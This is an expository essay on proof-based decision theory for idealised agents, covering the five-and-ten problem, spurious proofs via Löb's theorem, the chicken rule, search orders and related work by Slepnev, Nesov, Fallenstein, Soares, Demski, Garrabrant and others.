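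Although A() has this text, it cannot find out what it will return by running A(), because that run would start another, and so on without end. Running U() would not help either, because U() runs A(). Fallenstein's tutorial on agents of this kind, *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015), points out that the world can run the agent to determine what it does, while the agent has to use abstract reasoning about the world, such as proofs.

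### Searching from the best outcome down

Soares and Fallenstein give a shorter algorithm. It takes a description of the world, a description of the agent, a finite list of actions and a finite list of outcomes in order of preference:

```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() = a → U() = o" then return a
return the first action in the list
```

There is no separate chicken rule, because the order of the search serves the same purpose when the agent evaluates itself. An oracle again determines whether each proof exists.

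In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, U() runs A() for one player, runs A() again for the other, and looks up the first player's payoff. The possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the actions are C and D. The search goes like this:

| Outcome | Action | Does PA prove A() = action → U() = outcome? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | No. If A() returns C, both players cooperate and the payoff is 2. | The search continues |
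| 3 | D | No. If A() returns D, both players defect and the payoff is 1. | The search continues |
| 2 | C | Yes. | The algorithm returns C |

The proof in the last row is short. If the first call to A() returns C, the second does too because it runs the same program, so U() = 2. The search stops when it finds this proof and never tests the payoffs 1 and 0.

The payoff table alone does not establish the two negative answers. If PA could prove A() = D, it could also prove A() = C → U() = 3 by the principle of explosion. Soares and Fallenstein mention this danger and cite a result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, also of MIRI, that rules it out here.

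*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* runs the algorithm on a blackmail problem. An honest researcher has a copy of a wealthy agent's source code and can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The virus would hurt the researcher too, so the researcher releases it only after predicting that the agent will pay. The possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The algorithm first searches for a proof that Pay leads to outcome 0. There is none, because a researcher who predicts payment releases the virus. It then tries Refuse with the same outcome. If A() refuses, the researcher predicts this from the source code and doesn't release the virus. PA proves that refusing leads to outcome 0, so the algorithm returns Refuse. A causal decision theorist facing a virus already released would pay, since $100 million is less than $150 million.

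### Finding the copies

Nobody marked where the agent or its copies were in either example. U() can contain A() in any form, and the proof has to include whatever steps connect the two.

The advantage is clearest when a copy of the agent's program does not look like the original. Nesov rewrites Newcomb's problem so that the predictor runs a program A2(), which computes the same output as A() but need not otherwise resemble it. Someone who looked for A() in this code would find only the call that pays out. Setting the output of that call alone would leave the prediction fixed and favor taking both boxes. A proof search can use any proof that A2() = A(). From that proof, PA derives the same two conditionals as before.

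Nesov also considers a version in which U() receives the agent's action as an explicit input, while A2() still makes the prediction. This can lead a solver to treat the input as the only thing the agent controls. Nesov advises inserting A() into the code, forgetting where it was inserted, and working out all the dependencies from scratch.

A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post doubted that the proofs accomplish much. If the calls to A() are easy to see, one could replace each with a constant, run U(), and choose the constant that gives the highest payoff. This is graph surgery with one node for all the visible calls. Slepnev conceded that the proof search adds little in such cases, but made an exception for cases where the copy of the agent is disguised. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) defends the more complicated method on the same ground. Substituting other policies for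 the agent would evaluate simple problems correctly, but the purpose was to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

The method still finds only the copies that PA can prove to be copies. Slepnev remarked that the agent succeeds with a scrambled version of U() if its theory proves that the scrambled and original programs are equivalent. No algorithm can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs, and PA cannot prove the equivalence of some programs that always agree. A person with independent reasons to believe that two such programs agree could represent them with one node in a graph, while the proof search would treat them as unrelated.

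### Missing proofs and unwelcome ones

An agent that chooses by proof can sometimes choose correctly even when it finds no proof. Slepnev's slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* describe an agent that is asked whether it would like chocolate. It says yes if PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate, and otherwise says no. If the world gives chocolate to agents that say yes, the proof is immediate. Suppose instead that the world gives chocolate only to agents that say no. A proof that saying yes leads to chocolate would then amount to a proof that the agent does not say yes. But finding that proof would make the agent say yes, so PA would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, there is no such proof, so the agent says no and gets chocolate.

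In other problems, PA proves none of the conditionals that the agent needs. This happens, for example, when the payoffs depend on a sentence G that PA can neither prove nor refute, and that has no logical bearing on what A() returns. Suppose U() returns 10 if the agent chooses Left and G is true, or chooses Right and G is false, and returns 0 otherwise. The algorithm from Soares and Fallenstein then reaches its last line and returns the first action in the list, which may be the one worth 0. Slepnev's agent with the halting oracle gives up at step 2. One reader suggested counting an action as worth 0 when its payoff has no proof. Slepnev agreed that this would work but did not want to call the resulting agent optimal. Slepnev added that such gaps often arise in games between players in asymmetrical positions.

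Soares and Fallenstein expect trouble when other agents search for proofs about what UDT will do, since PA may then be too weak to settle the outcome. The algorithm also has no way to use probabilities. If an action leads to a good outcome only 80% of the time, PA cannot prove that it leads to that outcome.

An agent can do poorly even when it can prove what each of its choices would lead to. In a game that *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* takes from Slepnev, a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars as they wrote down; otherwise both get nothing. The person has heard that UDT predicts people very well, so they write 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent can simulate the person completely and can prove that any number above 1 would earn it nothing, so it writes 1 and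 gets $1 while the person gets $9. The paper finds it unsatisfactory that better prediction leaves a player worse off.

### What the proofs describe

By Gödel's completeness theorem, PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model of PA, meaning every mathematical structure in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary whole numbers are one such model. Non-standard models contain the ordinary numbers and also further elements that come after all of them, and the axioms apply to those elements too.

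"PA proves A() = a → U() = u" means that U() returns u in every model of PA in which A() returns a. Fallenstein's *Third-person counterfactuals* treats the models as "impossible possible worlds". To find out what would happen if the agent took an action, one looks at the models in which the agent takes it.

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, A() actually returns C, but it returns D in some non-standard models. A() checks whether certain proofs exist, and proofs are coded as numbers. A non-standard model can contain an extra element that fits the definition of a code for a proof, even though no real proof exists. In some models, such an element codes a "proof" of A() = D → U() = 3, and nothing codes a proof of A() = C → U() = 3. The search then stops at its second test and A() returns D. U() still runs the same program for both players, so the payoff is 1 in these models and 2 in every model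 where A() returns C.

Fallenstein turns this into a definition. An action leads to an outcome if PA proves that the outcome follows if the agent takes the action, and PA does not prove that the agent never takes it. The second condition guarantees a model of PA in which the agent takes the action. The definition assigns the action no outcome if there is no such model, or if the action is followed by different outcomes in different models, as with the sentence G, which is true in some models and false in others.

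### Judging a program that always returns Low

So far the agent has been evaluating its own actions. Soares's *A different angle on UDT* poses the more general problem of finding a procedure that takes any world and any agent in it and identifies that agent's best available action. The proof-based algorithm already has the right form, since it accepts descriptions of both the world and the agent.

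Soares tests the algorithm on a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. The agent is a one-line program that always returns Low. High is surely the best action, but the algorithm can report Med if it considers Med before High. It starts with outcome 3 and checks whether PA proves A() = Med → U() = 3. PA proves A() = Low from the one line of code, so it also proves A() ≠ Med. By the principle of explosion, A() = Med then implies anything, including U() = 3. The algorithm therefore reports Med as the best action and stops before it checks the sensible conditional A() = Med → U() = 2, which PA also proves. If High came first in the list, the algorithm would give the right answer for the same bad reason, since PA also proves A() ≠ High.

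The algorithm fails in the same way on the blackmail problem when the agent is a program that always refuses. PA proves that this agent does not pay, so it also proves that paying implies the best outcome, and the algorithm recommends paying.

The algorithm does better on itself because its own output is harder to prove. Proving what a UDT agent returns requires proving that certain proofs do not exist, which PA cannot do without proving its own consistency. Soares adds that a version using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, would give bad advice to an agent that uses PA. ZFC can prove that PA is consistent, so it can prove what the weaker agent does and then derive anything from the assumption that the agent acts differently. Slepnev had warned in 2010 that the method fails when one agent uses it to reason about another.

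Fallenstein's definition avoids the false answer. No model of PA contains a run in which the one-line program returns Med, so the definition gives no verdict on Med or High. Graph surgery gives a payoff of 2 when the output is set to Med and 3 when it is set to High. But it requires deciding which part of the world is the agent's output, and Soares doubts that the code of such a simple program determines this. In a variant discussed below the post, the world also uses a second program, l, with the same code as A(). Supposing that this code returns High could mean changing A() alone, which gives a payoff of 3, changing both programs, which gives 1, or changing l alone, which leaves the payoff undefined. The reply that describes this variant concludes that none of the three answers is objectively correct.

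## How the agent comes to take the five dollars

The proof-based method misjudges the program that always returns Low because PA can prove what that program returns. An agent that searches for proofs is harder to predict, but it can make the same mistake about itself. By Löb's theorem, it can find a proof that it takes the $5, and finding that proof causes it to take the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant show this with the following pair of programs:

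```
A():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
      "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
      where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y then return 5
    else return 10

U():
    if A() = 10 then return 10
    if A() = 5 then return 5
```

The agent takes the $5 only if it can prove that the $5 pays more, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the proof search is long enough, A() returns 5, even though the $5 does not pay more and one would expect the search to fail.

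### The derivation

Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0:

(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0).

We first show that PA proves □P → P. The argument below can be carried out inside PA. An asterisk marks each step that relies on knowing A()'s search procedure.

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. (*) A()'s search finds that proof, unless it finds another proof with x > y first.
3. (*) In either case, A() returns 5.
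4. U() therefore returns 5, by the code of U().
5. A() = 5 → U() = 5 is true, because both halves are true.
6. A() does not return 10, because it returns only one value.
7. A() = 10 → U() = 0 is true, because its first half is false.
8. P follows from steps 5 and 7.

So PA ⊢ □P → P, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ P. The proof supposed in step 1 therefore exists, and A() finds it and returns 5.

For step 2, PA must be able to derive which proofs the search covers, and for step 3, it must be able to derive what A() does after finding one. Both facts are in A()'s source code. The other steps use only the code of U() and classical logic.

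Both halves of P are true, so PA has not proved anything false. The mistake is to read the second half as a prediction of what taking the $10 would yield. A longer search does not correct the mistake, because it still finds the proof of P. Demski and Garrabrant compare this with a person who takes the $10 and imagines that they would have to be blind to take the $5. The person's absurd prediction is harmless because it concerns the worse option, but the agent's equally absurd prediction concerns the better one.

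*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a LessWrong post, objects that the argument uses "the agent proves P" to mean both that P has a proof in the theory and that the agent's search finds one. Step 2 does have this gap, because a proof of P might be too long for A()'s search to find. Replacing "P has a proof" throughout with "P has a proof within the search limit" closes the gap. The steps then follow from A()'s code, and a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that a short enough proof exists when the limit is large. Benson-Tilsen avoids the gap by giving the agent a halting oracle, so that it can identify every provable sentence.

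An agent hard-coded to look for one arbitrary sentence is also not very interesting, according to the post. A() looks for any sentence with x > y, but P is the only one it could find if PA proves only truths. The other two possibilities, with x = 10 and y = 0 or 5, both include A() = 5 → U() = 10. If A() found a proof of either, it would return 5 and U() would then return 5, so the sentence would be false.

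### Why the default matters

If Löb's theorem can prove P, it might seem equally able to prove the mirror image of P:

(A() = 5 → U() = 0) and (A() = 10 → U() = 10).

Two readers raised this puzzle in the comments on *Decision Theory*, the 2018 LessWrong post that presents the same example. If both arguments worked, A() would have to return both 5 and 10.

The mirror argument fails at step 3. Any proof with x > y makes A() return 5, but a proof of the mirror sentence does not make it return 10, because A() returns 10 only if it finds *no* proof with x > y. To complete the argument, PA would have to prove that certain proofs do not exist. For an unlimited search, this would amount to proving its own consistency. For a limited search, PA could prove it by checking every proof up to the limit, but the resulting proof would be longer than the limit. Eigil Rischel, one of the readers, concluded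 that finding no proof for the $5 may seem easy but is not *provably* easy.

Demski replied that the asymmetry must come from the agent's source code. If the agent checked first for proofs that favor the $10, the same reasoning would lead it to take the $10. Another reader asked why returning 5 should count as a failure, since A() isn't written to maximize anything. Demski answered that someone unfamiliar with spurious proofs might well write such an agent by accident, and that people had once seriously proposed something like it.

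Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* explains that the same problem affects any agent that compares its options with a fallback. Such an agent takes its built-in fallback unless it can prove within a time limit that another option pays more. If the fallback is the $10, the agent may prove that taking the $10 leads to a payoff of 1 and therefore take the $5. The problem matters because realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best possible, so comparing options with a fallback is a natural substitute for full maximization.

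An agent that only wants a payoff of at least 7 does not have this problem. It needs a proof of A() = a → U() ≥ 7 for the action a that it actually takes. Since it takes a, the antecedent is true, so the consequent must also be true if PA proves only truths. A spurious proof therefore cannot lead this agent to take the $5. Spurious conditionals become dangerous when an agent needs a claim about the action it does not take.

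### Why the search order matters

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the $10 the default. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof of what both actions lead to and takes the better action. This agent's choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it searches short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the sensible conditionals follow almost immediately from the code of U().

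Benson-Tilsen calculated how the order in which payoffs are tested affects a related agent with a halting oracle. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which PA proves the conditional. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. For the Löbian argument to work here, PA must prove both that a spurious conditional about the $10 has a proof and that the agent will test it before the sensible one.

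If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, it proves every conditional about that action, and the agent records whichever payoff it tries first. Otherwise PA proves only the conditional with the true payoff, and the agent records that. The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and the first payoff it tries for each action. Applied to the five-and-ten problem, with ties going to the $10, Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives these results:

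| First payoff tried for the $5 | First payoff tried for the $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 5 or 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0, 5 or 10 | 5 or 10 | $10 |

In the first row, the agent makes the right choice for a bad reason. If PA proves A() ≠ 5, the agent records 0 for the $5. It then takes the $10 whether it records 0 or 10 for that option, so A() ≠ 5 is true. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove A() ≠ 5. The 0 recorded for the $5 is wrong, but the error happens to favor the better option.

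### Who discovered the problem

*5-and-10*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, lists two arguments by that name. In the first, an agent reasons that it always maximizes money, so if it took the $5, the $5 would have to be worth more than the $10. This resembles the reasoning about actions 6 and 7 in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky was responding to the writer Gary Drescher, who had proposed an agent that picks the action implying the facts it most prefers.

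In the wiki's second argument, the agent proves that it will never take the $5. It follows that taking the $5 implies an arbitrarily high payoff, so the agent takes the $5. This cannot happen if PA proves only truths, because PA had proved that the agent would not take it. Slepnev used the same point in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* to argue that a proof-searching agent could not derive a contradiction from its false suppositions. This defence does not apply to the Löbian argument, which gives the untaken action a spuriously *low* payoff, so the agent has no reason to take that action and nothing contradicts the proof.

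According to cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice that spurious proofs threaten UDT. cousin_it is Slepnev's LessWrong username. The post gives no date for Fallenstein's observation, but the problem was known by December 2011, when Slepnev published Nesov's chicken rule as a safeguard against it. Slepnev wrote the March 2012 post after Nesov and another reader asked for a formal example. "The 5-and-10 problem" was already an established name by December 2013, when Fallenstein wrote the note on fallback options at a MIRI workshop.

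### Why spurious proofs stay short

In Slepnev's example, a separate program, Q(), gives the agent a proof. The world pays 5 if the agent returns 1 and 10 otherwise. The agent checks the proof and, if it validly shows that some action is best, takes that action. A proof that action 1 is best has to establish two conditionals: if the agent returns 1, the payoff is 5, and if it returns anything else, the payoff is at most 5.

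Q() searches only for a proof of this claim about action 1. If it finds one, the agent returns 1, which makes the first conditional true and the second vacuously true. PA can verify that finding a proof would make the claim true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The agent checks it, finds no error, and gets 5 instead of 10. Checking proofs for validity is therefore not enough to protect an agent, because whoever chooses which valid proofs it sees may be able to choose its action.

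Slepnev warns that a badly behaved proof search could also arise by accident. Suppose the branch of U() that pays 10 first runs a long, complicated calculation. A natural proof that this branch pays 10 has to work through the calculation, so it gets longer as the calculation does. The spurious proof stays about the same length because it establishes that the agent returns 1, which leads to the short branch, without working through the other branch. A search that favors actions with short proofs could then find the spurious proof first.

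Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about replacing a world program with an equivalent but less predictable one. Searching short proofs first is therefore safe in the simple five-and-ten problem but unreliable in harder worlds.

If Slepnev's long calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, action 1 would be the better choice. The agent might take action 1 because of the spurious proof, so its success would not show that it reasons well.

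It is less clear how easily this happens with an ordinary search that Q() does not control. A reader asked whether one could write a world where an agent searching proofs in order of length is certain to find a particular spurious proof first. Slepnev did not know, and found gaps in several constructions that another reader proposed.

### Conditioning on an action of probability zero

An agent that uses conditional probabilities has a similar problem, because the expected payoff of an action it is certain not to take is 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant note that standard probability theory makes such certainty hard to avoid. A coherent probability distribution gives probability 1 to every logical truth, and if the agent knows its own source code, those truths determine what it will do.

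The proof-based agent has too many conditionals about the action it does not take, while the probabilistic agent has no defined value for that action. A programmer might fill the gap by counting an undefined payoff as 0. An agent certain that it will take the $5 would then compare 5 with 0 and take the $5, so its certainty would be correct. If undefined payoffs instead counted as very high, the agent would take any action it was certain not to take, so its certainty would be wrong.

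More accurate probabilities do not necessarily help an agent. A comment below *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes a world that pays 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. The agent consults a function that gives 99% probability both to “if I return 1, I get 1” and to “if I return 2, I get 5”. The agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are then true, the first only because the agent did not return 1. Someone who graded the function on how much probability it gave to false statements would find nothing wrong with these two answers.

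Real reasoners do not know every logical truth, and an agent that learns over time may still keep taking the $5. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a post by Garrabrant, examines an agent that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them as it computes. Garrabrant shows that using a logical inductor does not guarantee that the agent will eventually learn to take the $10. The agent observes only the results of actions it takes, so if it keeps taking the $5, it gets no observations that could correct a low estimate of the $10.

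### Does a little uncertainty help?

Doubt about its situation does not protect an agent from the spurious proof. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that is 95% certain that it faces the five-and-ten problem. Suppose that in the remaining 5% of cases both actions pay the same amount, v. If the agent accepts P, its expected payoffs are:

$5: 0.95 × 5 + 0.05v = 4.75 + 0.05v

$10: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05v = 0.05v.

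The agent takes the $5, which makes P true. P is a statement about the programs A() and U(), so the agent's doubt about whether U() describes its actual situation does not affect the proof.

Uncertainty about the agent's *own action* removes the 0/0, but the result can be very misleading. In the cosmic-ray case, suppose that going right instead of left would gain the agent 10 if its circuits were intact. It goes right only when a cosmic ray has damaged them, and the damage leads to other mistakes that lose it 100. Given that it goes right, it is certainly damaged, so going right appears to be worth 10 − 100 = −90 compared with going left. Making cosmic rays rarer does not change this result, because their probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the conditional probability and cancels out.

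This conditional probability is accurate as a prediction, because someone who saw the agent going right should expect the other mistakes. But the agent wants to know what would happen if it went right because it had decided to, and malfunctions provide no evidence about that.

A commenter called Gurkenglas, writing below *Decision Theory*, proposed a more precise form of uncertainty. The agent chooses a probability for each action, never exactly zero, and searches for a proof that its payoff is some linear function of those probabilities. Suppose it found a proof of the spurious function, which gives 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10. It would then take the $10 with a tiny probability ε. The function predicts a payoff of 5 − 5ε, but the agent would get

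5(1 − ε) + 10ε = 5 + 5ε.

The spurious function would be false, so Löb's theorem could not make it self-fulfilling.

Garrabrant replied that this agent occasionally takes the $10, so it isn't merely uncertain about its action. That makes the proposal a kind of exploration, a separate remedy. Garrabrant also said the proposal might still fail if the agent has a twin with the same source code and both get nothing when their choices differ. Let p be the agent's probability of taking the $10. If the agent reasons that its twin will do the same, its payoff is 5 + 5p. By Löb's theorem it can also prove that the twin takes the $5, which gives a payoff of 5 − 5p. If the agent falls back on the $5 when it finds two conflicting payoff functions, its twin does too, which completes the Löbian argument. Gurkenglas answered that the twins' random choices might differ, so the agent could not prove that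 they would always match.

A reader commenting on Slepnev's 2012 post suggested adding a small chance that the agent changes its mind, which again raised the question of whether copies share randomness. Slepnev considered Newcomb's problem, in which both the prediction and the final choice run the agent's program. If both runs use the same random variable, the programmer has in effect told the agent where its copies are. If they use independent variables, the agent learns nothing from its random actions about how its ordinary choice affects the prediction, and still has to solve the original logical problem. Garrabrant similarly criticizes random bits that are guaranteed to affect nothing but the agent's action, arguing that a designer who provides them has already given the agent a causal counterfactual.

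### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI is a theoretical agent, introduced by Hutter in 2000, that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. It treats its actions as inputs from outside the environment, like a person playing a video game. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant called joint AIXI, which predicts its actions and its percepts (observations and rewards) as a single sequence.

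Joint AIXI evaluates an action by conditioning on it. Let h be the history so far, a the action and e the next percept. If νᵢ is a hypothesis about the whole sequence and wᵢ is its initial weight, the probability of e is

Σ wᵢνᵢ(h, a, e) / Σ wᵢνᵢ(h, a).

Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence, so hypotheses that predicted an action well gain influence over what it expects next. It never divides by zero when it conditions on an action, because its mixture gives every finite history a positive probability.

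Wyeth and Hutter prove that such an agent's predictions can be wrong even in a simple environment where every action is 0 or 1 and each reward equals the action before it. For some infinite sequences of actions, the agent never permanently settles on the correct prediction. The probability it gives to all the rewards so far, calculated step by step from the actions, falls towards zero. For ordinary AIXI in the same environment, the corresponding probability stays above a fixed positive number.

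The theorem proves a related failure, but not the five-and-ten failure itself. It does not use Löb's theorem or a spurious belief about an untaken action, and it does not show joint AIXI choosing the smaller reward. It also assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and the resulting sequence cannot be computable, which rules out a simple habit such as always choosing 1. When Wyeth and Hutter rescale the mixture so that its probabilities add up to 1, it does learn deterministic environments, even if an adversary picks the actions.

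*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents joint AIXI to illustrate the failures of this approach, not as a solution. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence of actions itself, and so whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

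## Repairs to the proof-based method

An agent that searches for proofs takes the $5 because PA proves that it does not take the $10, and every conditional about what happens if it takes the $10 follows from that. The oldest repair prevents PA from proving that the agent does not take a given action.

### The chicken rule

The first step of Slepnev's 2011 agent is the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action that PA proves it will not take. In a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov dates the rule to April 2011, when it was worded as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity."

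*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) relates the chicken rule to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If a universal predictor existed, a program could use it to predict its own behavior and then do the opposite. The chicken rule uses the same construction, with PA as the predictor and the agent as the program that does the opposite. As a result, PA contains no proof that the agent avoids any particular action, though what PA does prove remains correct.

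Slepnev's argument for Newcomb's problem also works for other problems if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. PA cannot prove A() ≠ a for any action a, because the agent would then take an action that PA had ruled out. It also cannot prove two different payoffs for the same action, because A() ≠ a would follow. So if PA proves a sensible conditional for each action, the agent cannot find any others, and it takes the best action, which in the five-and-ten problem is taking the $10.

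The rule also blocks the Löbian argument, which needed PA to prove □P → P, where P is the sentence that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 0. If PA proved P, it would also prove A() ≠ 10, because it proves A() = 10 → U() = 10. Under the rule, an agent that checks the $10 first would then take the $10, which would make P false. PA therefore cannot prove □P → P if it is sound, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

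Consistency alone is not enough. Slepnev first wrote that a proof of A() ≠ a would make the theory inconsistent, and changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. The difference matters for a theory such as PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", which is consistent by Gödel's second theorem but proves a falsehood. Call this theory S, and suppose that an agent using S checks the $10 first and the $5 second:

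1. S proves that S is inconsistent, and that an inconsistent theory proves everything. So S proves that S proves A() ≠ 10.
2. S can read the agent's code, so it concludes that the agent takes the $10 at the first check. Hence S proves A() ≠ 5.
3. S does not really prove A() ≠ 10, because it proves A() = 10 and is consistent. The agent passes the first check.
4. At the second check the agent finds the proof of A() ≠ 5 and takes the $5.

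A derivation in the same comments shows more generally that if an agent has two actions and uses a consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency, it takes whichever action it checks second, whatever the payoffs.

### What the agent gives up

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its source code would keep the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to probabilities. The obvious analogue is to immediately take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical theories, this might only raise the probability to an infinitesimal.

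The loss is limited because the agent gives up only *unconditional* predictions of its action. Nesov observes that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, "the first player cooperates" has to be unprovable, but "if the first player cooperates, so does the second" can still be provable, and the agent needs only the conditional to choose well. Nesov suggests that controlling an event may consist in being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given one's own choice. The lack of unconditional predictions would still be a problem for an agent that has to plan around its own later choices.

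Nesov at first hoped that the rule had solved a larger problem. Because PA rules out no action, adding the axiom A() = a to PA gives a consistent theory for every a, and each of these theories could describe the world in which the agent takes that action. Nesov was less enthusiastic in a later comment. One could get the same result by replacing A() with an equivalent program that the theory cannot analyse, but that requires finding every instance of A() in the world, which was the original problem.

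*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* calls the rule a hack that avoids one contradiction without defining how to construct counterfactuals. It also describes a case that, it argues, the rule misses. An agent pictures a number just before choosing it, and at no other time. From brain scans, the agent might prove that it will picture 5 without first proving what it will choose. Choosing 10 would require picturing 10, which contradicts the scans, so the agent can prove any payoff for taking the $10. Replacing the mental image with a perfect predictor leads to the same contradiction.

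The chicken rule also covers this case if the agent has a halting oracle. If the agent's theory proves that the agent does not picture 10, and that choosing 10 requires picturing 10, it also proves that the agent does not choose 10, which triggers the rule. The objection is stronger against an agent with a limited search, which might find the spurious conditional before the proof that it does not choose 10. It also works against an outside observer who uses the scans to judge the agent, because the agent's rule does not limit what the observer can prove.

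### Playing chicken without an oracle

Nesov's 2012 post also gives a version of the rule that an ordinary computer can run. The agent searches proofs in order of length. Suppose that the sensible conditionals have proofs no longer than L. If a spurious conditional did too, combining it with the sensible one for the same action would give a proof, only a few steps longer than 2L, that the agent does not take that action. So before it considers any payoffs, the agent checks all proofs up to that length and takes any action that one of them rules out. If PA is sound, there is no such proof, so no spurious conditional has a proof of length L or less, and the agent reaches the sensible conditionals first.

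The drawback is that the programmer has to know L, and so has to know in advance how hard the problem is. A reader added that a longer check changes the agent's program, which could make the proofs about it longer and so raise L. Nesov agreed that this was possible, although it does not happen in Newcomb's problem, where the proofs do not depend on how A() works.

In 2023 a LessWrong writer independently rediscovered the chicken rule as a way of threatening to do the impossible. The writer's program considers one action at a time, examining all proofs of length 1, then length 2, and so on. Once it finds a proof of how much utility the current action yields, it moves to the next action. If it finds a proof that it will not take the current action, it immediately takes that action. The program needs neither an oracle nor a value for L.

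The threat guarantees that any proof that the program avoids an action is longer than the shortest proof of the action's utility. Otherwise the program would find the proof that it avoids the action, and would then take the action. That run would be finite, so PA could verify it step by step and would prove both that the program takes the action and that it doesn't. This version therefore needs PA only to be consistent, whereas the version with the oracle needs PA to be sound.

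If PA proves no payoff for some action, the program's search never ends. The guarantee also does not rule out a spurious conditional with a short proof that does not rely on proving that the program avoids the action. The writer suggests searching for avoidance proofs a little further, for instance to 100 steps beyond the first payoff found. By Nesov's reasoning, though, the search may have to go as far as the combined length of the spurious and sensible proofs. A fixed margin is too small when the sensible proof is long, and choosing a large enough one again requires knowing roughly what L is.

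The same writer jokingly offers a version for people, in which someone walking past a lake who thinks "I definitely would not jump in" must immediately jump in. This rule is harmless only for a reasoner whose proofs are never wrong, and people routinely draw such conclusions from ordinary evidence.

### Searching from the best payoff down

Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm needs no chicken rule, because testing outcomes from best to worst gives the same protection. Suppose that PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a. Then PA also proves that a leads to the best outcome on the list, because it proves every conditional with A() = a as its antecedent. The agent finds this proof in its first round, unless it finds one for another action first. Either way, it takes an action that provably leads to the best outcome, and if PA is sound, it gets that outcome. Spurious conditionals can therefore arise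 only when the agent gets the best outcome anyway, so they do no harm.

Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem tests the $10 first. PA proves A() = 10 → U() = 10, so the agent returns 10 at its first test. PA can verify this short run, so it proves A() = 10 and hence A() ≠ 5. PA therefore also proves the spurious conditional A() = 5 → U() = 10, but the agent has already made the right choice.

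Here PA proves which action the agent takes, which the chicken rule would have made impossible, but this depends on the list of outcomes. Suppose someone adds a payoff of 20, which neither action yields, to the top of the list. If PA proved A() ≠ 5, it would also prove A() = 5 → U() = 20. The agent would then act on a proof that some action pays 20, but it would not get 20. So if PA is sound, it can no longer prove which bill the agent takes, even though the agent still takes the $10.

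### Which search orders are safe

In the last section, Benson-Tilsen's agent recorded one payoff for each action, and its choice depended only on the true payoffs and the first payoff on each action's list. We can use this result to work out which search orders are safe.

If there are two actions and no ties, the agent takes the worse action exactly when the first payoff it tries for the better action is lower than both the worse action's true payoff and the first payoff it tries for the worse action. Two cases of the five-and-ten problem show why.

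Suppose first that the agent starts by trying a payoff of 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10. If PA proves A() ≠ 10, the agent records 0 for the $10. It records 5 for the $5 in any case, because 5 is both the true payoff and the first one it tries. It then takes the $5, so A() ≠ 10 is true. We can formalize this argument in PA, so PA proves □(A() ≠ 10) → A() ≠ 10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() ≠ 10, and the agent takes the $5.

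Now suppose the agent starts with 10 for both actions and breaks ties in favor of the $10. It records 10 for the $10 whether or not PA proves A() ≠ 10, and it can't record more than 10 for the $5. It therefore takes the $10. Because PA can prove this too, the agent records a spurious 10 for the $5, but the tie rule means it still takes the $10.

For more than two actions, Benson-Tilsen says that one action *dominates* another if its true payoff and the first payoff tried for it are both higher than the first payoff tried for the other. The agent takes the only action that dominates every better action and that no worse action dominates. Benson-Tilsen proves that there is always exactly one. The result need not be either extreme, as in this example:

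| True payoff | First payoff tried | Dominates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | The action worth 20 | Not taken |
| 10 | 7 | The action worth 20 | Taken |
| 20 | 0 | None | Not taken |

The action worth 5 does not dominate the action worth 10, because 5 is less than 7. The agent therefore takes the middle action.

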